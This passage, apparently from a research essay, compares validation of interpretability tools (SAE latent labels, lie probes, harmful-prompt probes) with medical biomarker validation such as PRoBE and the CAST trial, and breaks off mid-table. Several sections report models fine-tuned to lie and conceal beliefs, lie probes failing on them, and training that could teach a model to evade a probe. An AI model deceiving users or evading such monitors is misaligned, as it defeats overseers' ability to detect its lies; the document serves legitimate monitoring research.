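EleutherAI, a research group that develops open tools for interpretability, gives the example of a latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" has perfect precision but poor recall, because the latent is inactive on most uses of the word. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" has perfect recall but leaves out the activity after "won't". (EleutherAI uses the two terms the other way round, because it treats the label as a prediction of the latent's activity.)

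Automated scoring tests how well a language model can use a label to make predictions about other passages. In simulation scoring, the language model predicts the latent's activity on every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activity. In detection scoring, the language model decides whether each passage activates the latent. Fuzzing is the test with marked words that Heap and colleagues used on random networks.

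A detection test that uses equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages can give a high score to a label that is much too broad. Suppose the test uses 100 passages that activate the latent and 100 that don't, and the label fits 95 of the first group and 5 of the second. Then 95 of the 100 passages that fit the label activate the latent. But if the latent is active in only one in 1,000 ordinary passages, a sample of 100,000 contains 100 that activate it and 99,900 that don't. At the same rates, the label fits 95 of the first group and 4,995 of the second, so only about 2% of the passages that fit the label activate the latent.

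### The strongest examples

The examples that activate a latent most strongly are rarely typical. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues found that labels based only on these examples were often concise and accurate for them but missed the rest of the latent's activity. Labels based on examples from the whole range of activation strengths risked being too vague to be useful.

Anthropic named a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet after the Golden Gate Bridge. The passages that activate it most strongly are about the bridge, and artificially increasing its activity made the model talk about the bridge. But Anthropic's automated rater scored a typical passage that activates the latent as irrelevant to the bridge. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates by eye, from Anthropic's graph, that the label fits less than 10% of the activations.

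Suppose such a latent is active on 10,000 tokens and the label fits 900 of them, including the 20 strongest. Someone who reads only those 20 will conclude that precision is 100%, when it is 9%. If the label fits 850 of the 1,000 strongest activations, counting only those 1,000 as positive raises precision to 85% but misses the other 50 mentions of the bridge. The strength of the 1,000th activation is then the detection limit, and the label needs to state it.

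One commenter on the post objected that strong activations should count for more, because removing weak ones changes the model's predictions less. That may justify a label for steering the model, but it does not help a researcher who wants to use any activation of the latent as a sign that a text is about the bridge.

### Feature absorption and recall

Examples that activate a latent, strongly or weakly, don't show where it should have been active but wasn't. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) looked for such cases using an easily checked property, the first letter of a word. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, one latent appeared to represent "starts with S". It was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", although the model could spell "short" and a linear probe found the word's first letter in the model's activations.

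A second latent, for the word "short", carried the missing information instead, because its direction included a small component of "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. Deleting the second latent made the model worse at naming the first letter, but not if they had first removed that component.

Training produces it because of the penalty on activity. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activations for "short" contain s + t. An SAE with one latent for each direction needs both at strength 1, for a penalty of λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. If the second latent instead points along s + t, rescaled to length 1, it can rebuild the same vector alone at strength √2. This reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ with no loss of accuracy. The same reduction is available whenever one feature implies another,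 as "short" implies "starts with S".

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested on language models, and no SAE latent matched the linear probe at identifying first letters. They counted a case of absorption only when a single latent had taken over the information. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, reports that several latents often share this information, so the original measure probably undercounts absorption.

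Absorption resembles biotin's effect on a blood test, where the reading is low even though the substance is present. Absorption is a particular problem for monitoring. A latent for deceptive text might not activate on some kinds of deception because more specific latents had absorbed them, and looking at its examples would not reveal this.

Low recall also affects latents for broader topics. In a July 2024 update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers collected passages that a language model rated highly relevant to a topic, such as brain science. The latents they had previously highlighted for these topics were inactive on most of the passages, including one about the growth of nerve fibres. Other latents were active on some of the passages these missed, so a group of latents may represent a topic better than any single one.

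Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, estimated how common the problem is without relying on labels. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a latent, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated the latent. Of 1,347 latents with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth.

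The new passages were good imitations. Human judges, who didn't know where each text came from, rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its examples, compared with 83% of genuine examples. But each latent was tested on only ten texts, so one that responds to 70% of similar texts would respond to five or fewer about 15% of the time. Tian and colleagues also excluded most of the SAE's latents, because they were rarely active or needed a long context.

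### Are the scores repeatable?

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 latents in each of two models while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured repeatability by the intraclass correlation, the variation between latents divided by the total variation. A value of 1 means that repeating the procedure gives each latent the same score. A value of 0 means that the scores don't distinguish one latent from another.

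When only the random set of examples changed, the correlation was about zero for simulation scoring, 0.07–0.18 for detection and 0.16–0.35 for fuzzing. Rewording the label mattered much less for simulation and detection, with correlations of 0.82–0.93. Average scores were also fairly stable. For one model, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text.

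A low correlation can also mean that the latents are all about equally easy to describe, which leaves little variation to measure. In either case, a researcher can't use one set of examples to pick out the best-labelled latents. For simulation and detection, the ten highest-scoring latents from one set overlapped with the ten from another about as much as chance would predict. Averaging over several sets would help, as it does with repeated laboratory readings.

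### What counts as a second method?

Repeating a measurement cannot expose an error that occurs every time. Verification needs a method that could fail for different reasons.

The simplest test of a label is to write new prompts from it and check whether the latent responds. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a latent whose published label was third-person singular verbs. Text written to fit that label did not activate the latent, which was responding to the word "Hates" in film titles. The prompts should also include close alternatives that do not fit the label, such as other San Francisco landmarks for the Golden Gate Bridge latent. *FADE* (2025) combines four measures of how well a label fits, including the latent's response to the described concept and the latent's effect on the model's output, and finds that any single measure can mislead.

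A separately trained probe is a stronger check when reliable labels exist, as they do for first letters. But a probe trained on the prompts that produced the "cryptographic keys" latent could also respond to the word "keys" rather than to failure. The probe needs examples from a different source, in which the suspected confounder varies independently of the property being measured.

For circuits, exact patching can serve as the targeted assay. It is too slow to run on every edge in a large model but practical for the few dozen that a gradient method has selected. A second gradient method is less informative, since both may be wrong where gradients poorly predict the effect of a large change.

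Another SAE is also a weak check if it has the same design, training text or seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection used the same starting seed. They concluded that an earlier success in matching latents across layers with these SAEs probably depended on the shared seed.

A decomposition with different assumptions is a better test. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) replaced single directions with small groups of directions. In Mistral-7B's activations, the names of the months form a ring. An ordinary SAE split the ring among many latents, while one group captured all of it in calendar order. The new design also showed less absorption, but on GPT-2 it reconstructed the activations less accurately than an ordinary SAE of comparable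 size.

### Useful without being unique

Defenders of SAEs can reply that a decomposition can be useful without being unique. Two accurate maps can divide the same country into different regions. Paulo and Belrose similarly describe an SAE's latents as a practical way to divide up the activations, not as a list of the features the model uses.

Gerasimov and colleagues provide evidence for this reply. They found that the latents that rarely recurred lay in a region of the activations with fewer effective dimensions, and that this region was similar across SAEs. They reproduced the pattern with artificial data in which 20 of 100 known features lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the plane but divided it along different directions. The unstable latents also mattered less individually. Removing them did less damage to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even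 when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for their lower activity.

The reply is convincing when researchers save one SAE and validate a particular latent in it for a stated use, just as a hospital can rely on one well-calibrated instrument. It is also convincing when they use the SAE only to generate hypotheses and test them with other methods. It fails for claims about how many features a model has and for claims that the model lacks a particular feature. Paulo and Belrose found that some latents with no counterpart under another seed still had labels that scored well, including a latent for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. If a researcher finds no latent for deception in one SAE, an SAE trained with another seed might still have one.

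## What counts as an independent sample for a neural network?

A latent can recur under every random seed and have an accurate label, yet still be useful only on the kind of text its discoverers collected. Medical researchers check for the equivalent problem with external validation, which tests a biomarker on data from a different source.

Testing a biomarker on a random split of one dataset is weaker than testing it at another hospital, because both parts of the split come from the same scanners, freezers and local mix of patients. A marker that depends on any of these will pass the first test but will probably fail at another hospital, where they differ.

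### How the PRoBE design works

A second hospital helps little if its researchers also compare the wrong people. In 2008, a group led by Pepe proposed a design called PRoBE (prospective specimen collection, retrospective blinded evaluation) for studies that measure how accurately a marker classifies people. It has three steps:

1. Enrol a cohort of the people for whom doctors would use the marker, and store specimens from all of them before anyone knows their outcomes.
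2. Once the outcomes are known, draw cases and controls at random from that cohort.
3. Measure the marker without telling the laboratory which specimens came from cases.

Staff who don't know the outcomes can't treat the two groups' specimens differently, as staff probably did with some of the ovarian cancer data. Random selection from one cohort also gives a realistic mix of people. The cases include mild and early disease, and the controls include people with other illnesses that might raise the marker.

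The design discourages researchers from matching controls to cases, for example by age, without a specific reason. Matching by age prevents age from explaining the result, but the matched controls no longer represent the people who would take the test, so their false-positive rate is hard to interpret. Many probes have a similar limitation because researchers train them on matched pairs, such as the same statement after instructions to be honest and after instructions to lie. This keeps the topic constant, but the false-positive rate on such pairs may be very different from the rate in ordinary conversations.

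A PRoBE study of a lie probe might begin with 100,000 conversations from a deployed model. Reviewers would decide which replies were lies without seeing the probe's scores, and the researchers would then run the probe on a random sample of both lies and honest replies. The probe studies discussed below instead start with examples whose labels the researchers already know, just as a Phase 2 biomarker study starts with patients who already have a diagnosis.

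### How many prompts is a template worth?

Prompts from the same template are not independent samples. Suppose researchers test a probe on 1,000 prompts, made by filling in 50 templates 20 times each. If the probe classifies one prompt correctly, it will probably classify others from the same template correctly too. The within-template correlation, ρ, measures this tendency. When ρ is 0, the probe's results on prompts from the same template are no more alike than its results on prompts from different templates, and when ρ is 1, the probe classifies either all of a template's prompts correctly or none of them.

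With n prompts in total and m from each template, the effective number of prompts is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

Suppose 1,000 prompts are built from templates, with 20 prompts per template. If the correlation ρ between results from the same template is 0.5, the effective sample size is 1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 95. A probe that gets 80% of the prompts right would have a 95% confidence interval of 77.5–82.5% if all 1,000 were independent. Allowing for the templates widens the interval to about 72–88%.

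| Templates | Prompts per template | Total prompts | Effective prompts (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 95 |
| 50 | 200 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 667 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2 |

Adding templates helps a great deal, whereas writing ten times as many prompts from the same templates adds almost nothing. Researchers should also keep all prompts from a given template in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the probe can learn the template in training and use it in the test.

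Changing the topic does not make samples independent if the template stays the same. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on honest and false answers to 12 geography questions, using the activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The probe perfectly separated honest from false answers in science and history. But the answers in all three subjects shared a surface structure, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned this structure instead of anything specific to deception. The three subjects may therefore provide only one independent example of how to make a model lie.

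### Leaving out a whole dataset

Templates written by one team may also share habits of wording, so a stronger test holds out all the data from one source. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) did this for probes that detect harmful inputs, such as requests for dangerous information and hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI agent. Fomin, who works for the security company Zenity, used about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, 47% of them malicious.

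Fomin evaluated the probes with ordinary cross-validation, dividing the prompts at random so that every dataset contributed to both training and testing. Fomin also trained a probe on all the datasets except one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a probe scores a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one.

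| Model | Random split | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama, the share of pairs that the probe ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Part of the increase may be an artefact, because the 8.8% figure combines scores from separately trained probes whose scales may differ.

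A probe can do well on a random split by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones, and a classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from SAE latents with 96.6% accuracy. But this doesn't fully explain why accuracy drops on datasets the probe hasn't trained on. One dataset had equal numbers of malicious and harmless prompts, so recognising it wouldn't reveal the label. Accuracy on that dataset was still only 69.1% when the probe hadn't trained on other prompts from it, compared with 94.5% when it had.

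The obvious remedy, removing the directions that identify the dataset, reduced average accuracy by 1.75 percentage points, whereas removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect. Fomin infers that information about the source and information about harm partly overlap in the activations. Six other standard remedies also failed to close the gap.

*False Sense of Security* (2025) found a larger drop with a similar kind of probe. Accuracy was above 98% on data from the same source as the training set, but 15 to 99 percentage points lower on other data. Accuracy can fall close to zero if, for example, the new dataset contains only malicious prompts and the probe labels them all harmless.

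### Spectrum bias

Even data from a new source may contain only easy cases. Spectrum bias arises when the cases and controls in a study are easier to tell apart than those encountered in practice. A blood marker that distinguishes patients with advanced cancer from healthy volunteers may miss small tumours and give false alarms in people with other diseases.

Han and Liu (2026), in *Liquid Biopsy and Nonendoscopic Biomarkers for Precision Early Detection of Esophageal Cancer*, describe a three-marker blood test that detected 85.5% of cancers overall, 77% of those at stage I, and only 56% of those at stage 0, the earliest stage. If screening found mostly stage 0 and stage I cancers, in equal numbers, the same test would have a sensitivity of about 67%. Han and Liu note that, in the studies they reviewed, sensitivity was consistently higher overall than for early-stage cancers, because tumours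 release more material into the blood as they grow.

Deception probes have a similar problem. The easiest way to collect lies and honest answers is to instruct a model to lie or to be honest. But developers would mainly want a probe to catch lies that nobody requested, among ordinary replies that include jokes, fiction and honest mistakes. Instructed lies may be easier to detect than unrequested ones, just as advanced cancer is usually easier to detect than early cancer.

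### Models trained to lie

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) compares models prompted to lie with models fine-tuned to do so. The researchers first tested lie detectors on 31 models prompted to lie about trivia, and found that the detectors generally worked better on more capable models. They then fine-tuned models to hide something without any instruction in the prompt. One of these models treated the user as a woman, using feminine forms when it translated the user's words into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

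Three of the detectors use the model's activations or the probabilities of its answers:

- The Apollo probe, adapted from earlier work, learns from true statements that follow instructions to be honest or deceptive.
- The Did-You-Lie probe asks the model whether it has just lied, then reads its activations as it answers yes or no.
- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 questions that have nothing to do with the lie and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of yes and no.

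The table shows median results. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so 0.5 is chance.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

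The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was close to chance on trained lies, but it still tended to score lies above honest answers (AUROC 0.75). Part of its failure therefore came from the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues had set to flag 1% of replies to ordinary instructions. They also found an error in how the probe's original developers had set their threshold. Correcting the error reduced the probe's sensitivity in the original test from at least 96% to 73.2%, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

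The trained models had been fine-tuned, and they also told a different kind of lie from the prompted ones. To separate these two effects, Cooney and colleagues prompted ordinary models to keep the same secret about the user's gender. The Did-You-Lie probe did well on these models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so fine-tuning probably caused its drop in accuracy on the trained ones. The other two detectors were near chance, so they had trouble with this kind of lie even without fine-tuning.

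A fourth detector, a separate language model that read the suspect model's written reasoning, did much better on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But to make sure the trained models were lying, Cooney and colleagues had discarded any response in which the model's reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. They acknowledge that this gave the detector an advantage. It is another form of spectrum bias, because the filter would remove lies in which a model concealed its belief even in its reasoning.

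Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models, but these covered only seven hidden behaviours and came from two closely related base models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, so they are not 13 independent examples of trained lying. The researchers also made all 13 by having a model imitate instructed behaviour, and lies that emerged from ordinary training might be easier or harder to detect.

### Confounders that datasets share

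Testing on a new dataset does not expose a confounder that the new dataset shares. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested earlier probes on 8,916 answers from three models. The models answered each question once as a helpful assistant and once in the role of someone who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician.

Most of the earlier probes did well on Llama 3.3 70B when only the false answers followed a role-play prompt, but a probe could succeed in that test by detecting the role-play. Von Klinski and colleagues then put the same role-play prompt before both true and false answers. The AUROC of one version of the Apollo probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438, and that of the Did-You-Lie probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328. The AUROC of a probe trained on the DolusChat dataset barely changed, from 0.906 to 0.901. That dataset paired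 honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt, so the prompt could not be used to tell them apart.

The low scores depend partly on what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says in its ordinary role, even if it fits the character. One could reasonably object that an actor playing a flat-earther isn't lying. That view may explain the Did-You-Lie result, because a model playing a flat-earther might well say it had lied after stating that the Earth is round. But a probe that scores true answers as lies is no use to a developer who wants to stop users from receiving false information.

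The team also tested for a more general confounder. Models usually obey instructions and usually tell the truth, so a probe trained on ordinary examples could learn to detect obedience instead of truth. In one test, the model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, and the false answer, "[11]", followed it. For Llama, all but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on this test.

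von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe that included examples in which the model had to disobey to tell the truth. It scored 1.000 on the obedience test and 0.976 when both answers followed the same role-play prompt. The perfect score is unsurprising, since the training examples broke the same link between truth and obedience as the test did. The role-play result is better evidence of generalisation. But on Gemma 4 31B, the Did-You-Lie probe passed all three of the paper's confounder tests almost perfectly and still scored only 0.171 on role-play, so the tests probably missed at least one important confounder.

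### Can broader training solve the problem?

A general signal of truthfulness may exist that probes miss because their training data are too narrow. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) provides some support for this. On Llama-3.3-70B, probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on, but one trained on an unusual kind of lying scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. A probe trained on all the kinds did well on every one. At least one direction therefore works across all these datasets, but training on a single kind of data did not produce it.

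This result does not show that the combined probe would work on a kind of lying missing from its training data. To test that, researchers would have to leave out each kind in turn, as Fomin did with datasets.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, recommend separate probes for different kinds of deception. Their best general probe improved the AUROC by 0.032 over the earlier approach, while choosing the best probe for each kind improved it by 0.108. But they made that choice after seeing the results, so the larger figure is an upper limit. Their tests on synthetic data suggest that developers could come close to it if they knew in advance which kind of deception to expect. In medical terms, Natarajan and colleagues propose a narrower context of use for each probe.

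### One network or a family of networks?

New prompts count as independent samples for a claim about one network, but a claim about a family of networks has to be tested on new networks. Running a million prompts through GPT-2 small is like taking a million blood samples from one patient, which would describe that patient precisely but reveal little about anyone else.

| Claim | What researchers need to sample again |
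|---|---|
| The probe works on this network for similar prompts | Templates |
| The probe works on this network for text from elsewhere | Datasets from other sources |
| Networks trained in this way represent the property | Training runs with new seeds |
| Language models in general represent the property | Models with different designs and training data |

A company that monitors a single model needs only the first two kinds of sample, because it makes no claim about other networks. But fine-tuning changes the network. The Did-You-Lie probe's performance dropped even though Cooney and colleagues had retrained the probe for each fine-tuned model, which suggests that developers should validate a probe again after fine-tuning.

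Researchers usually can't transfer a probe unchanged between separately trained networks, because the same position in the list of activations means something different in each. They have to train a new probe for each network, so a study of many networks validates the training procedure rather than any single probe. The procedure may work much better on some networks than on others. When Fomin held out a dataset of attacks on AI agents, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of the attacks and the probe for Qwen-3.5-2B detected none.

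There is little evidence about how findings vary across training seeds. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that most circuit studies examine one model, often at a single point in its training. Researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 small typically do not know whether the same model trained from another seed would have it. Biderman and colleagues add that researchers who average over seeds treat differences between seeds as noise, often without saying so. This assumption is reasonable for a claim about a training method, but not for a claim about a particular deployed network.

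More evidence exists on transfer between models. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, developed a test of whether two models perform a task by the same method, without first identifying the method. They alter parts of one model outside its circuit for the task, which should leave its method unchanged. They then check whether the altered model's activations are closer to those of the original or those of the second model. If the two models use the same method, the original and the second model should be equally likely to be closer, and the score is near 1. If the original is always closer, the score is 0.

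They first tried this on small networks built to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Networks that sorted the list scored only 0.01 on average against networks that counted its entries. They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task of completing sentences with the right name. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, which found one method in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models.

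Sun and Toneva conclude that researchers could study a small Pythia model to learn how a larger one completes these sentences. Their evidence supports this for one task, but the GPT-2 family included only two models, and two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models. The low score between families is a stronger reason not to extend a result from GPT-2 small to language models in general.

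### Glyph's latents at other hospitals

Some researchers have tested SAE latents on patients at other hospitals. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used three neural networks to turn abdominal CT scans, radiologists' reports and laboratory results into lists of numbers. They trained an SAE on each kind of data from 14,652 Stanford patients, producing 4,285 latents in total. They then tested every latent for associations with each of 141 diseases diagnosed one to four years after the scan. After a Bonferroni correction for 604,185 tests, 4,463 associations involving 397 latents remained significant.

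The team then applied the same networks and SAEs, unchanged, to other patients. This is closer to external validation in medicine than most probe studies are, because only the patients change. The scans also came before the recorded diagnoses, as PRoBE requires, although some patients may already have had an unrecorded disease.

| Patients | Number | Associations that replicated |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out patients at Stanford | 3,667 | 69.3% |
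| A community hospital outside Stanford | 17,224 | 74.3% |
| Four Mayo Clinic hospitals | 6,085 | 54.7% |

The Mayo figure excludes laboratory data, which most Mayo patients lacked. An association counted as replicated if it was statistically significant in the same direction, so the replication rate depends on the number of patients. This probably explains why more associations replicated at the community hospital than among Stanford's own held-out patients.

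Holland and colleagues tested the latents' labels separately. A language model compared 20 patients in whom a latent was highly active with 20 in whom it was inactive or nearly so, and wrote a label for it. The model then received the label and a shuffled set of 40 new patients, and had to identify the 20 in whom the latent was highly active. A latent counted as interpretable if the model was at least 75% accurate. Among the held-out Stanford patients, 88.6% of the latents from radiology reports passed. At the community hospital, 76.6% of the interpretations held, as did 86.7% at the Mayo Clinic. Only 52.5% of the latents from CT scans were interpretable by this method, which relied on the radiologists' reports to describe the images.

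A label can remain accurate at a hospital where the latent's associations do not replicate. The label "metastatic disease" was accurate at every site. Of that latent's 32 associations with later diagnoses, 25 replicated among the held-out Stanford patients and 26 at the community hospital, but none at the Mayo Clinic. Holland and colleagues attribute the Mayo result to differences in how hospitals record diagnoses. If so, the latent was still detecting the same thing at Mayo, but the outcome was measured differently.

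Replication also doesn't rule out confounding, because sick patients tend to have many abnormal results at any hospital. After the team adjusted for age, smoking and other latents, only 26.8% of the associations at the original site remained significant. A latent for fluid in the abdomen lost 54 of its 68 associations.

The analysis treats every scan as independent, although many patients had several. The 14,199 scans from the Mayo Clinic came from 6,085 people. If repeat scans added no information, the Mayo standard errors would be too small by a factor of at least 1.5, and some weak associations would appear to replicate by chance. Resampling whole patients instead of scans would correct the standard errors.

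### Goodfire's Alzheimer's study

*Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes a much smaller study by Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in the result. Goodfire examined Pleiades, a model that another company, Prima Mente, had trained on human DNA and its chemical markings. A classifier built on Pleiades could detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood.

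Goodfire found that nine SAE latents, all strongly correlated with fragment length, accounted for most of the classifier's performance. It then built a simpler test using only fragment lengths. From 2,478 candidate measurements, it kept the 11 that were selected in at least 90 of 100 bootstrap samples of the training patients.

The training data contained more than 30 billion DNA fragments, but they came from only 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's. For a claim about patients, the sample size is 81. The bootstrap samples were drawn from the same 81 people, so they could not show whether the 11 measurements would be useful in anyone else.

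Goodfire tested the classifier on 25 people from a separate cohort, who differed in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them. The AUROC was 0.78, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.56–0.95. Adding two established kinds of DNA measurement raised it to 0.84 (0.66–0.97). Alone, those measurements had AUROCs of 0.55 (0.29–0.79) and 0.54 (0.31–0.78).

Goodfire says that fragment length generalised better than the established measurements. The estimates favour fragment length, but with 25 people the intervals overlap widely, and the page gives no interval for the difference. Goodfire acknowledges that the sample is small and that fragment length may reflect how the samples were collected instead of the disease. The new cohort tests only whether fragment length marks Alzheimer's. That Pleiades itself relies on fragment length is a separate claim about one network, and testing more patients would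 not be enough to settle it.

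## Must a feature cause the behaviour it marks?

If DNA fragment length does mark Alzheimer's disease, doctors could use it for diagnosis even if the fragments do not help cause the disease. The same is true of PSA, and a drug that only cleared PSA from the blood would leave the tumour unchanged.

A surrogate endpoint has to meet a stricter requirement. Researchers need to know that a treatment which improves the surrogate also improves the outcome that matters.

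### Prentice's criteria

The best-known statement of this requirement comes from the statistician Ross Prentice. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, defined a surrogate as a measurement that can replace the true outcome in a test of whether a treatment has any effect. Let S be a patient's surrogate readings up to time t, x the treatment, and λ the death rate at time t. Prentice's two main conditions are

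λ(t; S, x) = λ(t; S)

λ(t; S) ≠ λ(t).

The equation means that once doctors know a patient's surrogate readings, also knowing the treatment would not change their estimate of the risk of death. The inequality means that the readings must help predict death. Prentice also excludes treatments whose effects on the surrogate cancel out and leave the average risk unchanged.

Suppose that 10% of patients with an irregular heartbeat die within a year, compared with 4% of other patients. A drug corrects the heartbeat in 80% of the patients who have an irregular one. If the same death rates apply to people taking the drug, their mortality falls from 10% to 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 4% = 5.2%. But if the drug also damages the heart in some other way, those rates no longer apply, and mortality could even rise.

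Whether the equation holds depends on the treatment. Prentice gives the example of blood pressure, which may be a good surrogate for heart disease in a trial of blood-pressure-lowering drugs but is unlikely to be one in a trial of cholesterol-lowering drugs.

### The CAST trial

Patients who have more than ten premature heartbeats an hour after a heart attack face a higher risk of sudden death. Suppressing these beats with drugs therefore seemed a promising way to save lives, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether it did.

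According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients. A drug suppressed the premature beats in 1,727 of them, and the investigators randomly assigned these patients to the drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

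Premature beats did predict death, so Prentice's inequality held, but his equation did not. If the drugs had left the risk of death at each level of premature beats unchanged, mortality would have fallen, and it did not. A lack of effect on the surrogate can't explain this failure, because one of the drugs had reduced premature beats in every patient in the comparison.

The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016) uses CAST to illustrate why a correlation is necessary but not sufficient for a surrogate. Validation generally requires a clear mechanism and several randomised trials in which the effect on the surrogate predicted the effect on the outcome. Blood pressure, LDL cholesterol and the amount of HIV in the blood have met this standard for particular uses. The working group makes an exception where the biomarker is close to being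 the disease itself. For example, regulators accept the absence of hepatitis C virus 12 weeks after treatment as a surrogate largely on observational evidence.

### Association in patients and in trials

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's equation a very high and probably unrealistic standard. The equation is also hard to test. Researchers used to adjust for the surrogate and check whether the treatment effect disappeared, but Le Coent, Legrand and Rondeau (2025), in *Tutorial for Surrogate Endpoint Validation Using Joint modeling and Mediation Analysis*, explain that this adjustment can give biased results if something else influences both the surrogate and the outcome.

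Many statisticians now compare results across trials. In *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) distinguish individual-level surrogacy, where patients with better surrogate readings have better outcomes, from trial-level surrogacy, where treatments with larger effects on the surrogate have larger effects on the outcome.

A candidate can meet one condition and fail the other. When breast cancer patients receive drugs before surgery, the tumour sometimes disappears completely. In these patients, later events such as relapse occurred at less than half the rate seen in patients whose tumours remained (hazard ratio 0.44). Yet across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on the rate of complete disappearance explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on later events. By contrast, in eight trials of drugs for early HER2-positive breast cancer, the effect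 on disease-free survival explained 85% of the variation in the effect on overall survival.

Buyse and colleagues give three reasons a good predictor can fail this way. The treatment may affect survival directly, as in CAST. Patients with milder disease may do better on both measures, which creates a correlation even if neither affects the other. Doctors may also treat patients more aggressively when the surrogate looks bad, which narrows the difference in survival.

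### Watching a feature and acting on it

A probe used only to monitor a model is like a diagnostic marker. If the probe flags lies accurately under the conditions in which it is used, it doesn't matter whether the model relies on the direction the probe reads. Anyone who changes the feature, or trains the model to change it, needs evidence about how such interventions affect the model's behaviour.

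| Use of the feature | Medical counterpart | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Flag replies for a person to check | Diagnostic marker | Accuracy on the replies the model will produce |
| Change the feature to change the behaviour | Target of a drug | Effect of that edit on the behaviour |
| Train the model to lower a probe's score | Surrogate endpoint | Evidence that such training reduces the behaviour |

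Suppose developers train a model to score lower on a lie probe. The model might lie less, or it might lie as often but with different activations that the probe no longer detects. The score falls in both cases, and the developers can't tell from the probe's accuracy before training which to expect, just as the link between premature beats and death did not predict the result of CAST.

Developers could test for trial-level surrogacy by training the model in 20 different ways, measuring how each changes the probe's score and the rate of lying, and checking whether the change in score predicts the change in lying. They would need a way to detect lies that doesn't depend on the probe.

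Experiments on networks also avoid a basic limitation of medical trials. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers never observe the same person both with and without a treatment. With a network, a researcher can run the same prompt with and without an edit and measure the difference exactly, though it is difficult to decide what that difference means.

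### What ablation, patching and steering test

Ablation tests whether a component is necessary for a behaviour by removing the component's contribution and checking whether the behaviour gets worse. Patching can test whether a component is sufficient. The researcher disrupts the behaviour, for example by changing the name in a prompt, then restores one component's original activation and checks whether the right answer returns.

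The two tests can disagree, for example when a network requires both of two components, A and B, or when either one is enough.

| Test | Network needs both A and B | Either A or B is enough |
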